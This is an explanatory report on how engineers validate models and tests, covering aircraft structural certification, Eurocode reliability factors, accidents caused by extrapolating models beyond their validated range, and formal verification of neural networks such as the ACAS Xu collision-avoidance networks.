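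Limit loads are predictions. If the real load in a manoeuvre is 10 per cent higher than the calculated limit load, the safety factor of 1.5 falls to 1.36. Manufacturers must therefore check their load calculations against measurements in flight, unless they can show that the method is reliable. The European regulator, EASA, warns in *CS 25.301 Loads* that some local loads, such as those on flaps and slats or from buffeting of the tail, are typically hard to predict even for a manufacturer with experience of similar aircraft.

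### When a calculation counts as proof

Section 25.307 requires proof of strength for every critical loading condition. The manufacturer may rely on analysis only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise it must test the structure. The same computer program can therefore provide acceptable proof for an aluminium wing but not for a carbon-fibre one.

The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), which explains how to comply, accepts standard formulas for simple structures in which the path of the load is clear. For complex structures, it considers finite element models reliable only after full-scale tests have validated them. How much new testing a manufacturer needs depends on how far the design departs from one it has already tested:

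| Class of structure | Relation to tested designs | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New | Significantly different design or materials | Analysis plus new tests to limit and ultimate load |
| Similar new | Comparable design and materials | Analysis validated by earlier tests, plus limited new tests |
| Derivative | Nearly identical design, materials and stress levels | Analysis supported by earlier tests |

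If a heavier version of an aircraft has thicker parts and larger fasteners but the same layout, the original tests may be enough. Changing the rib spacing may require more tests.

A manufacturer can also rely on tests alone, but the specimen may be stronger than average. The test loads must therefore be higher if a part carries flight loads and has no backup. For metals, the FAA accepts an increase of 15 per cent. A fitting with a limit load of 100 kilonewtons must then survive 172.5 kilonewtons instead of 150.

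### From coupon to airframe

Manufacturers test structures in a sequence known as the building-block approach, or the test pyramid. They break many small specimens, fewer large ones and usually a single complete airframe. Each level checks a different part of the model:

| Level | Example | What it checks in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Coupon | Small strip of material | Strength and stiffness, including the A- and B-basis values |
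| Element or detail | Joint, access hole, end of a stiffener | Local stresses and the way the part fails |
| Subcomponent | Wing panel, rib, section of a spar | How parts share load, for example after the skin buckles |
| Component | Complete wing or fin | How load spreads through the whole assembly |
| Full airframe | Wings and fuselage together | Loads across the main joints, and the overall model |

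The small tests are easier to repeat and control, as in the hierarchy that ASME recommends for validating simulations. But a coupon has no joints, and a wing panel in a test rig has artificial supports at its edges. Only the larger tests show whether the model correctly predicts the load on each part.

Engineers apply many loading conditions to the full airframe, up to limit load, and compare the measured strains with the predictions. They can apply only a few ultimate loads, because each may bend the structure permanently. Sometimes they combine several conditions in one test, so that each part carries its own worst-case load. Damage from repeated loading requires separate tests.

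A test can reveal a problem even if the structure survives. Suppose the model predicts that a panel will stretch by 0.30 per cent at limit load, but it stretches by 0.36 per cent. At ultimate load, the panel will then stretch by about 0.54 per cent instead of the predicted 0.45. If it fails at 0.50 per cent, the calculated margin does not exist. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to investigate any mismatch between test and analysis, whether or not the structure failed early.

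In such an investigation, engineers usually go back to testing smaller specimens. A wing that breaks in one place under one combination of loads may not show whether the material was weak, the joint carried too much load or the skin buckled in an unexpected way. Engineers can distinguish between these explanations by reproducing the failure in cheap specimens, then correct the model and repeat the larger tests that relied on it.

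### The A380 and 787 wings

In February 2006, Airbus bent the wings of an A380 test airframe upwards until one broke between its two engines. It failed at about 1.45 times limit load, roughly 3 per cent short of the required 1.5, with the wingtip deflected by 7.4 metres. Airbus presented the result as evidence that its finite element model was accurate.

An error of 3 per cent is small for a structure of that size, but Airbus had designed the wing to be as light as possible, so it had almost no spare strength beyond ultimate load. Airbus added about 30 kilograms of reinforcement and used the test data to refine its analysis. The regulators certified the aircraft that December without requiring Airbus to break a second full set of wings. They accepted a calculation for the last few per cent of strength because the test had come so close to ultimate load and had shown where the wing was weak.

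In November 2008, Boeing tested a large section of the 787's composite wing box to destruction. The following May, it loaded the wings of a complete test airframe, and layers of composite separated at the side-of-body joint, where the wing meets the fuselage. The damage was at the ends of the stringers, long stiffeners attached to the upper wing skin. It affected only small areas, but the local stresses were higher than Boeing's model had predicted, and the damage appeared below ultimate load.

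Boeing postponed the first flight a few days before it was due. It redesigned the joint, installed new fittings at 34 stringer ends and repeated the test in November 2009. The aircraft first flew in December, and the reinforced test airframe withstood 1.5 times limit load the following March. The original model had got the loads wrong in a critical joint, so a corrected calculation was not enough on its own.

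The FAA later stated in its guidance that the need for more testing after a failure below ultimate load depends on how well the manufacturer understands the failure and how far the test validates the analysis.

### Partial safety factors

Most buildings and bridges are one of a kind, so engineers cannot break one to check the design of the rest. They test materials, joints and beams, but rely on calculation for the complete structure. Modern design codes replace the single factor of safety with partial safety factors, which allow for each uncertainty separately.

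Under the Eurocodes, Europe's standards for structural design, engineers normally multiply permanent loads, such as the weight of the floors, by 1.35. They multiply variable loads, such as people and furniture, by 1.5 because these are harder to predict. A column that carries 1,000 kilonewtons of permanent load and 400 of variable load must therefore be strong enough for 1,950. Where weight helps, for example by holding down a roof in high wind, engineers do not increase it. For materials, they start with the characteristic strength, which 95 per cent of the material should exceed, and divide it by 1.15 for reinforcing steel and 1.5 for concrete.

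To choose these factors, code committees need a way to compare the safety of different structures. They use the reliability index, usually written β. If resistance R and load S are independent and normally distributed,

β = (mean of R − mean of S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²),

where σ_R and σ_S are the standard deviations. Suppose a beam's resistance is 300 ± 30 kilonewtons and the highest load in its lifetime is 150 ± 25. The average margin is 150 and its standard deviation is √(30² + 25²), or about 39, so β is about 3.8. The beam fails if the margin falls below zero, which has a probability of about 6 in 100,000.

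The index depends on scatter as well as averages. If the resistance were 300 ± 60, its average would still be twice the average load, but β would fall to 2.3 and the probability of failure would rise to about 1 in 100.

Committees can work backwards from a target index to partial factors. In the original example, the beam is most likely to fail with resistance and load both at about 211 kilonewtons. The resistance that 95 per cent of such beams exceed is 251 kilonewtons, and the load that only 5 per cent exceed is 191. Dividing that resistance by 1.19 and multiplying that load by 1.11 brings both to about 211. An engineer who uses those two factors reaches an index of 3.8 without calculating any probabilities. A real code has to use the same few factors for many kinds of structure, so the index varies somewhat between them.

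### What 6 in 100,000 means

An index of 3.8 is also the Eurocode target for ordinary buildings over 50 years. The target rises to 4.3 for structures whose collapse would have severe consequences, such as grandstands. Committees chose these targets largely by calculating the index for structures designed under older codes that had served well, then setting the new factors to give similar values. The probability of failure therefore comes from a convention calibrated to past practice rather than from a count of collapses.

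The calculated probability of failure also depends heavily on parts of the distributions that nobody has measured. If the load in the example has the same mean and standard deviation but follows a Gumbel distribution, which engineers often use for extreme winds, the probability rises from 6 to about 83 in 100,000. A few decades of wind records may fit both distributions reasonably well.

The calculation also leaves out mistakes. A reliability index for Sleipner A would have looked acceptable because it would have used the same underestimated shear force as the rest of the design. Errors in design, construction or use cause many collapses, and engineers address them mainly through independent checks and inspections. The European standard warns that the index does not necessarily indicate how often structures fail, because it ignores human error. Other omissions make the index too pessimistic.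 For example, an overloaded beam in a real building can often pass some of its load to neighbouring members.

These problems matter less when engineers compare two similar designs using the same assumptions, because many of the errors affect both designs in the same way. A new material has no record to calibrate against, so committees need tests or larger safety factors before they can claim the same level of safety.

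### Replacing aircraft tests with simulation

Aircraft manufacturers also want to do less testing, which is slow and expensive. In certification by analysis, they rely more on simulation to show compliance, often with fewer physical tests. In *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a draft memorandum on airliner structures, EASA asks manufacturers to compare the conditions covered by tests (the validation domain) with those in which they want to use the model (the application domain).

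The easiest case is an application that lies entirely inside the validation domain. For example, a manufacturer tests the most severe loading conditions and uses the validated model for the milder ones. An application entirely outside the domain needs new tests. A model of a bird striking a metal structure, for instance, cannot support claims about a composite one without them, because composites break differently. EASA considers an application that partly overlaps the domain the most challenging case. This can happen when a manufacturer increases an approved aircraft's weight and wants to justify the higher loads by analysis alone.

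One option in the draft is to set a threshold in advance, such as 80 per cent of the maximum allowable strain, above which the manufacturer considers more testing. EASA also warns that many minor changes can add up to a significant one. It offers no general formula for deciding whether two designs are similar enough, and acknowledges that this decision requires engineering judgement and can lead to long discussions with applicants.

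EASA had not finalized the draft more than five years after publishing it. In December 2025, the agency's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda* listed it as under review following public comments. *Aeroelastic certification with EASA*, a presentation by one of the agency's structures experts (Garcia, 2026), places it among future developments. Herman and Doeland write in *Reliability of Composite Analysis* that certification of composite airframes still depends heavily on physical tests. They want the discussion about reducing tests to start with "similar new" structures, for which evidence from earlier tests supports the model.

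Simulation has made more progress in other areas of certification. The FAA has a method for certifying aircraft seats by analysis, although a manufacturer still tests a representative seat. In September 2026 the European standards body EUROCAE announced, in *New Publication*, guidance on assessing the handling of vertical take-off aircraft. Under this guidance, piloted simulations can replace some or all of the flight tests. But SAE International's *Recommended Practice for Using Modeling and Simulation for Certification of Aircraft* (2025) excludes structural design.

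Flutter shows why regulators often want both analysis and tests. For airliners, EASA accepts analysis supported by ground vibration tests, wind tunnel tests or flight tests. For light aircraft, Garcia describes flight testing as the last safety net, but says it is not normally reliable on its own. Engineers need the analysis to find out which vibrations to excite and how quickly their damping may fall as speed increases.

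Analysis alone is sometimes acceptable for a modified light aircraft, but it is hard to decide which modifications are small enough. Garcia warns that a local change can affect flutter in a distant part of the structure. Even a coat of paint adds weight to a control surface and can upset its balance.

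## Accidents in which a model was used outside its domain of validity

EASA's comparison of tested and intended conditions helps only if engineers make it and act on the result. In five well-documented failures, engineers relied on a model or test in conditions that the supporting evidence did not cover. In most of these cases, someone had already pointed out the gap.

Some of these failures happened because engineers extrapolated along a known variable, for example by applying a formula fitted to small objects to a much larger one. Others happened because the model left out a phenomenon that had made no difference in earlier designs. A component with a good record can also fail when engineers reuse it in a changed system, if that record depended on some feature of the old system.

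### Tacoma Narrows, 1940

By the 1930s, bridge designers could calculate how far a suspension bridge would bend under traffic or a steady wind. Their method, deflection theory, allowed for the way the main cables change shape under load. In simplified form,

EI d⁴v/dx⁴ − H d²v/dx² = q,

where v is the deflection at a distance x along the deck, EI is the deck's resistance to bending, H is the tension in the cables and q is the load that extra cable tension does not carry. In a long, heavy bridge H is large, so the cables provide much of the stiffness and the deck can be shallower. Experience seemed to confirm this. Griggs (2022) notes that the Golden Gate Bridge had a far shallower stiffening truss than the shorter Williamsburg Bridge.

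The main span of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, was 2,800 feet (853 metres) long. According to American Heritage's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Falling Down*, the old rule of thumb limited a span to 150 times the depth of its stiffening. The first design had trusses 25 feet deep, a ratio of 112. Leon Moisseiff, a consulting engineer who had worked on the Golden Gate Bridge, argued that 8 feet would be enough, a ratio of 350.

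The state's chief engineer objected, but the federal agency paying for most of the bridge sided with Moisseiff. Theodore Condron, who reviewed the design for another federal lender, noticed the deck was also unusually narrow for its length. He recommended widening it from 39 to 52 feet, then deferred to Moisseiff. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, but engineers did not think the same forces mattered for a bridge of this size (The Engineer's *This week in 1941 failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*).

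On 7 November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a wind of about 40 miles an hour twisted the deck until it fell into the water. In a second article, Griggs (2022) quotes the federal investigators' conclusion that the bridge could safely resist static forces and that oscillation had destroyed it. Deflection theory could not have predicted this, because nothing in the equation depends on time. A twisting deck changes the flow of air around it, and the air can then push in the direction the deck is already moving. A simple equation for the angle of twist θ is

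I d²θ/dt² + (c − a) dθ/dt + kθ = 0,

where I is the deck's inertia, c its damping, k its stiffness and a the push from the air, which grows with wind speed. If a exceeds c, each twist is larger than the last. A net damping of just −1 per cent of the critical value would double the twist in 11 cycles. The bridge was twisting about 12 times a minute, so that would take less than a minute.

A board of leading engineers studied the problem from 1942 to 1954, and researchers tested models in a wind tunnel. The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, has a deeper truss and slots in the deck (Invention & Technology).

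### The Comet, 1954

De Havilland knew that the Comet, the first jet airliner, went beyond existing experience. The pressure difference between its cabin and the outside air, P, was about 50 per cent greater than in other airliners. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the report of the court of inquiry, the company designed the cabin for 2½P, when British rules required 2P, and tested two sections of it to 2P. De Havilland and the regulator both believed that a cabin that survived 2P would not fail through fatigue in service. When doubts about this grew, the company tested the front section for fatigue in 1953. It withstood 18,000 applications of about P before a crack at a window corner ended the test. De Havilland expected a Comet to make about 10,000 pressurised flights, so the margin looked ample.

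In January 1954, Comet G-ALYP broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights. In April, G-ALYY crashed near Naples after 900. Investigators then put a third Comet, G-ALYU, in a water tank and pressurised its cabin repeatedly. The cabin burst from a window corner after 3,060 flights, of which 1,230 were real and the rest simulated in the tank. The court of inquiry attributed the Elba accident to fatigue. It could not give a definite cause for the Naples accident because the wreckage could not be salvaged, as the minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1955).

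The lost airliners were well within the tested range for number of flights and working pressure, but their cabins had never been exposed to pressures as high as the test section had. De Havilland had pressurised that section about 30 times to between one and two times the working pressure before the fatigue test. Arnold Hall, who directed the government laboratory that investigated the crashes, suggested that this had lengthened the section's fatigue life.

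A simple calculation shows how this could happen. The investigators estimated a stress of 296 MPa at the window edge at pressure P, which implies 593 MPa at 2P if the metal stays elastic. Suppose the metal yields at 350 MPa. At 2P the edge stretches permanently, and when the pressure drops, the surrounding skin compresses it to 350 − 593 = −243 MPa. Each later flight takes the edge from −243 to only +53 MPa, and cracks grow slowly when the metal is mostly in compression. G-ALYP had been proof tested to 1⅓P. The same calculation gives a stress of −45 MPa after that test and a peak of 251 MPa on each later flight.

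Ordinary scatter may also have contributed. Investigators expected the lives of nominally identical cabins to vary by a factor of at least nine at such high stresses, but the test section had lasted for 20 times as many pressurisations as G-ALYY.

De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that the overpressure might have lengthened the section's life, but thought the test result left enough margin to allow for this. The court found his conclusion reasonable given what engineers knew at the time. That finding seems generous, because nobody knew how large the effect was, and tests on small notched samples could have given some idea. The court recommended much wider use of strain gauges. It also thought manufacturers would probably need to test two complete cabins, one under static loads and one under repeated loads, which would prevent the static test from strengthening the fatigue specimen.

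### Northridge, 1994

A steel-framed building can survive a severe earthquake if its beams bend permanently near the columns without cracking. In the early 1970s, Egor Popov and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, bent welded beam-to-column connections back and forth and found that they could perform well. The beams were 18 and 24 inches (46 and 61 cm) deep. Building codes later accepted this type of connection without requiring further tests.

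To save money, designers then concentrated earthquake resistance in fewer frames with larger members, and beams 36 inches (91 cm) deep became common. Larger beams have thicker flanges and need larger welds. For a crack-like flaw of size a under stress σ, the tendency to fracture is roughly

K = σ√(πa),

and the crack spreads when K exceeds the toughness of the metal. If the largest flaw grows in proportion to the flange, doubling the flange's thickness raises K by 41 per cent at the same stress. Many contractors had also adopted a faster welding process that left less tough metal in the joint.

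On 17 January 1994, an earthquake struck Northridge, in Los Angeles. Inspectors later found fractured beam-to-column connections in more than 100 buildings with steel moment-resisting frames, although none collapsed. *Studies in Steel Moment Resisting Beam-to-Column Connections for Seismic-Resistant Design* (Blackman and Popov, 1995) reports that engineers had considered these frames the best available design for seismic areas before the earthquake. But in 1993 Engelhardt and Husain had published tests in which similar connections performed erratically, some of them fracturing after little permanent bending. Their beams were no deeper than those Popov had tested, so beam size cannot fully explain the fractures.

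Code authorities withdrew their general approval of the connection. Three engineering organisations formed the SAC Joint Venture (2000) to investigate and write new design guidance. US standards now require tougher weld metal and limit how far a test result can apply. For example, a test beam must be at least 90 per cent as deep as the beam it represents. Engineers also started trimming the beam flanges a short distance from the column, so that the beam bends there before the weld cracks. One California hospital's connection failed its qualification tests but performed very well with trimmed flanges.

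### Ariane 5, 1996

The Ariane 5 rocket used almost the same inertial reference system as Ariane 4 to measure its motion and direction. The system's software converted a quantity related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the quantity had stayed safely below this limit.

Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, according to the inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996). On the first flight, on 4 June 1996, a value related to this velocity exceeded the limit of the inertial reference software about 37 seconds after ignition. The backup inertial reference unit shut down, followed about 0.05 seconds later by the active one, which ran identical software. The main computer treated the resulting diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that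 had not occurred, and the rocket broke up.

The calculation was useless after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it continued for about 40 seconds of flight so that controllers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need this feature, but the project kept it to avoid changing software that worked.

Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow. They protected four, partly to limit the computer's workload, and left three unprotected, including the one that overflowed, because they believed that physical limits or a large margin made them safe. The project partners agreed not to put Ariane 5's trajectory in the inertial reference unit's specification, so the supplier never tested the unit on it. In 1992 they dropped a plan to include real units in simulations of the complete flight. After the accident,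 a simulation with the same software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

The Lions board recommended switching off the calculation at lift-off, adding trajectory data to specifications and testing as much real equipment as possible in complete simulated flights. It also told the project to identify every implicit assumption in the software about the range of its inputs.

### Columbia, 2003

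Crater was a formula for how deeply debris would penetrate the tiles that protected the space shuttle from heat. For given materials, the depth p follows

p ∝ d (L/d)^0.45 (V − V*)^(2/3),

where d is the debris's diameter, L is its length, V is its speed and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), tests with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches had shown that Crater predicted more damage than occurred, so engineers considered it conservative.

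On 16 January 2003, a block of insulating foam struck the space shuttle Columbia's left wing during launch. Boeing analysts made two estimates of its size, equivalent to 800 and 1,920 cubic inches. The accident investigation board's best estimate was 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the volume of the largest test piece. The foam's speed, density and proportions were within the limits of Crater, the formula used to predict penetration, but its diameter was 6 inches and the limit was 2 inches. Crater makes penetration proportional to diameter for pieces of the same shape and speed, and nobody had tested whether this held for such large pieces.

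Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The analysts discounted this partly because the formula ignored the dense lower layer of each tile. That was a reasonable physical argument. They also noted that Crater had overpredicted damage in the small tests, but this was a much weaker reason, because an error can change sign with scale, as the reactor code's error in coolant bypass did.

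The foam had in fact hit the wing's leading edge, which was made of a carbon composite instead of tiles. For this material, the team used a similar formula calibrated in 1984 with ice cylinders of just over 2 cubic inches. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and one of the team's scenarios had the foam hitting at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts judged that it would not penetrate at that angle. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and Columbia broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

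The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice and had reservations about applying it to this foam, but did not consult the more experienced team that had previously done this work. Mission managers never received a full account of the uncertainties. They also declined to request images of the wing in orbit, which could have shown any damage directly. NASA later fired foam blocks at carbon panels, used the results to develop better simulations, and introduced its standard for models and simulations.

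### Classifying the failures

Most of the cases involve more than one kind of failure, but one usually explains more than the others:

| Case | Main failure | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Tacoma Narrows | Missing phenomenon: air forces that depend on the deck's motion | The deck was also far more slender than usual |
| Comet | Missing phenomenon: the effect of earlier overpressure on fatigue | The test section also differed from a complete cabin |
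| Northridge | Extrapolation to larger beams | Welding had changed, and some smaller connections performed badly too |
| Ariane 5 | Reuse in a changed system | Horizontal velocity also exceeded its earlier range |
| Columbia's tiles | Extrapolation to larger debris | The tests had hit single tiles, not groups |
| Columbia's wing edge | Reuse of an ice formula for foam | The foam was also about 500 times larger than the ice |

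These accidents called for different remedies. Tests with larger pieces would have improved Crater, but testing a model of the Tacoma Narrows deck under a heavier static load would not have revealed the oscillation. The Ariane 5 engineers already had the necessary software and trajectory data and only needed to test them together.

Whether some of these models were ever validated is disputed. Ariane 5's managers considered the inertial units fully qualified because they had passed their own tests. Lions and colleagues accepted the technical arguments for leaving the units out of the flight simulations, but thought it risky to assume that separate tests or use on Ariane 4 had validated them for the new rocket. The Columbia investigators wrote that Crater's predictions were conservative within its validated limits, but they also found, in a finding reproduced by Spaceflight Now, that NASA's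 tools, including Crater, were inadequate for assessing debris damage even before launch. At Northridge, the code's approval covered beams of all sizes, although the early tests did not. The evidence might have justified a narrower approval, but the 1993 tests cast doubt on even that.

### Success as a cause of failure

In *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (1977), Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker argued that many bridge disasters follow a pattern. Early designs of a new type are cautious enough that some effect is too small to matter. As the type succeeds, designers make it longer, lighter or more slender and forget why the early versions were safe, until the neglected effect becomes dominant. Their cases included the Dee Bridge (1847), the Tay Bridge (1879), the Quebec Bridge (1907), Tacoma Narrows (1940) and the box-girder bridges that collapsed around 1970. These failures came about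 30 years apart, roughly long enough for a new generation of engineers to take over.

Tacoma Narrows fits Sibly and Walker's account well, but it is not an independent test because they used it to develop that account. Northridge is better evidence, since engineers extended a successful connection to larger beams until fracture became important. The Comet fits poorly because it was a new type of aircraft with no long record of success, and de Havilland tested it more severely than the rules required. With Ariane 5, past success encouraged engineers to keep old software, but the trajectory changed in one step.

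After an earlier shuttle flight lost foam, NASA justified further flights on the grounds that foam had caused no serious damage in 112 flights. Even if those flights were independent and alike, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk of such damage was below about 2.6 per cent per flight. After Columbia had launched, the chair of the mission management team wrote in an email that the "rationale was lousy then and still is".

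These cases are a biased sample, because people study them only when something has failed. The George Washington Bridge opened in 1931 with a main span of 3,500 feet, nearly twice the previous record, and at first had no stiffening truss. It is still standing, largely because its deck is so heavy. A fair test of Sibly and Walker's account would count successful extensions as well as failures. Blockley (1977), in *Analysis of Structural Failures*, found that human error was the dominant cause of 23 major structural accidents, but compared them with only one existing structure. The Columbia investigators happened to find one extrapolation that had not caused the accident. NASA had certified the shuttle's bolt catchers, which trap fragments when the boosters separate, by extrapolating from tests of similar ones, without testing the hardware it flew. Nobody knows how many similar extrapolations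 go unnoticed because nothing fails.

### What the new checks miss

Engineers can catch extrapolation by writing down limits on beam depth, debris size or trajectory, but only if they list the right variables. Checking the Comet's pressure and number of flights against the 1953 test would have revealed no problem, because the list would not have included earlier overpressure. Testing the complete system can reveal effects that nobody listed, but only if the test reproduces them. The tank test of G-ALYU, for example, left out vibration and landing loads, and one investigator estimated that its 3,060 flights were equivalent to about 2,500 in service.

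Unexpected behaviour in service can also show that a model is missing something. The Tacoma Narrows deck had moved visibly in the wind since it opened, and researchers were testing a scale model and proposing remedies when the bridge collapsed. Foam had damaged shuttles before the Columbia accident, and Titan's sensors recorded signs of damage before its last dive. In each case people saw the signs but did not take the system out of use in time. There was less warning with the Comets, and G-ALYP broke up four days after a scheduled inspection was completed.

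## Formal verification of neural networks and validated models around them

A proof can cover inputs that nobody thought of testing, including the combinations that engineers left off their lists in the accidents above. For a neural network, someone must first state exactly which inputs the proof covers and which outputs are acceptable. This is feasible for some networks. For others, engineers may do better to rely on something around the network that they already understand, such as physical equations or a simple safety device.

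### How a verifier bounds an output

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input in a stated set makes a network produce an unsafe output. Suppose a network takes one number x between −1 and 1, feeds it to two units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and adds the results. Any output above 1.5 counts as unsafe.

The simplest method tracks the range of each unit separately. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the requirement. The bound is loose because it includes the case where both units equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

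A better method keeps track of x. Over this range, max(0, x) is at most the line (1 + x)/2, and max(0, −x) is at most the line (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves 1, so the output cannot exceed 1.

The verifier could also split the problem at x = 0. Only one unit is active on each side, so even the simple method gives a maximum of 1 for each half. Large networks usually need both techniques, because the straight-line bounds get looser with every layer and the verifier has to split the cases they leave undecided.

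Splitting a network with 300 such units could require checking up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, cases. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. For large networks, verifiers therefore usually use methods that never prove a false statement but may fail to prove a true one.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known test case comes from ACAS Xu, a system for preventing mid-air collisions involving unmanned aircraft. Its developers used a large lookup table to convert sensor measurements into one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. According to *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table because it used so much memory. Each network has 300 hidden units, about 13,000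 weights and five inputs: the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

*Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, introduced a verifier for these networks, along with ten properties that the networks should have. Some of the original checks took days, and some never finished. Verifiers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for 186 problems based on the same networks and properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved all of them, proving that the property holds in 139 and finding a counterexample, an input for which the network violates the property, in the other 47.

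When a verifier finds a counterexample, an engineer has to decide whether to correct the network or the property. One property requires that a network not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The verifier in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) took 0.01 seconds to show that each of two networks violates it. But Katz and colleagues had excluded those two networks from their test of this property. Both handle encounters in which the aircraft will stay vertically separated for about a minute or more, so "clear of conflict" may be a sensible output.

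Proving all ten properties would not show that two aircraft will miss each other, because each property concerns a single advisory, while a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move in response. Some verifiers can combine a network with equations of motion, for example to check whether a car keeps a safe distance for a set time. The result also depends on how well those equations describe the vehicle.

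### Larger networks

The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track, or 94 per cent. This does not mean that it could verify 94 per cent of the networks in use, because the people who propose problems often simplify them for the tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe one set based on image-classifying transformers, which its proposers cut to two or three layers because transformers are so hard to verify. The 2026 problems included the following:

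| Network | Weights | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advisory |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same label for every point in a box around a sentence and its rewordings |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label if each colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Indoor robot vision | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Same label if the camera moves by a tiny amount, such as 0.01 mm |
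| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label if between one and all 150,528 colour values change slightly |

DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the language models in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, has 671 billion weights, almost 5,000 times as many as the largest network here.

Training a network to be easier to verify makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 in every colour value. It labelled 57 per cent of the test images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the correct label was stable for only 35 per cent. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255, the figures were 84 and 66 per cent.

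Verifiers can also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The runner-up gave none, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months. The organisers want every claimed proof to eventually come with a certificate that a separate program can check. Rounding is harder to deal with. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds at every step, so a result very close to the limit may change with the hardware or software.

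### Local stability and safe behaviour

Most of the properties in the table concern local stability, meaning that the network gives the same answer for every input close to a chosen one. For example, a verifier might prove that a network will still recognise a photo of a stop sign if every colour value changes by up to 2/255, which rules out adversarial examples within that range. The proof does not cover the same sign in fog or a photo taken from a metre to the left. Local stability also does not make the answer correct, since a network could mistake the sign for a speed limit sign across the whole range.

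A more useful property would cover every image of a car 10 metres ahead, but nobody can write a formula for that set of images. One group of researchers instead used a second neural network, which generates road images from a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. A verifier can then check whether the distance estimated from each generated image is close enough to the distance used to generate it. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and nobody has proved that these match what a real camera would see.

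The sentence classifier has the same limitation. It is meant to recognise safety-critical questions, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small network then classifies. The verifier checks only the small network, and the language model may turn an unusual rewording into numbers outside the verified box.

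A chatbot has too many possible inputs to list. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only observe a model's outputs may have to try every prompt, so a proof is practical only if a compact rule describes the set of prompts. A proof also needs a rule that defines which outputs are acceptable. A rule that bans the word "cyanide" would block a chemistry lesson that mentions it and allow a recipe that uses another name for it. Nobody has a formal definition of "does not help a poisoner", and although proofs based on an explanation of the network's internal mechanisms might be shorter, they would still need that definition.

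### Substitutes for physics codes

The specification is much easier to write when a network imitates something that engineers can already calculate. For example, an engineer can compare the ACAS Xu networks' advice with the original table at every entry. Engineers also use networks and other fast formulas, called surrogates, to imitate simulation codes too slow to run thousands of times. The response surface in the first CSAU demonstration was an early surrogate. If engineers doubt a surrogate's answer, they can run the full code for the same inputs.

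They can also check the answer against the governing equations. For the heated rod used earlier to test a code, the exact temperature was sin(πx) and the heat source was kπ² sin(πx). Suppose a surrogate returns 4x(1 − x) instead, which is exactly right in the middle of the rod and at both ends. Putting it into the equation gives a heat source of 8k everywhere, while the real source is about 9.9k in the middle and zero at the ends. They can detect the error from this mismatch without knowing the exact solution.

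In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025), Jakeman, Barba and colleagues adapted the engineering approach to models learned from data. Many of their sixteen recommendations are familiar from simulation codes, such as verifying the code on idealised problems, validating the model for a stated purpose and quantifying its uncertainty. They also recommend that developers document the data, test how sensitive the results are to the model's settings, and compare the model with alternatives.

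In *Enabling Real-Time Training of a Wildfire-to-Smoke Map with Multilinear Operators*, Morrow, Crockett and colleagues (2026) applied these recommendations to a surrogate for wildfire smoke. The full code, which simulates a fire and the atmosphere together, is too slow for studying many possible fires. They used 7,339 snapshots from this code to build and test a surrogate that takes a map of when each place caught fire and predicts where the smoke goes. The surrogate is a polynomial formula rather than a neural network, but the same checks apply to both. It trains in under 30 seconds and makes each prediction in less than a millisecond.

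In a self-assessment, Morrow and colleagues marked fifteen recommendations as met and one, on calibration, as not applicable. Jakeman worked on both papers. The team also trained a simple version of the surrogate only on simulations of medium drought and tested it on low and high drought. One measure of accuracy, the overlap between predicted and simulated smoke, fell from 0.61 to about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. They describe the surrogate under these conditions as "essentially uninformative", and think this is because drier fuel gives off proportionally more smoke and the surrogate has no input for moisture. Since they choose their drought scenarios in advance, they can deal with this by training on every one they plan to study.

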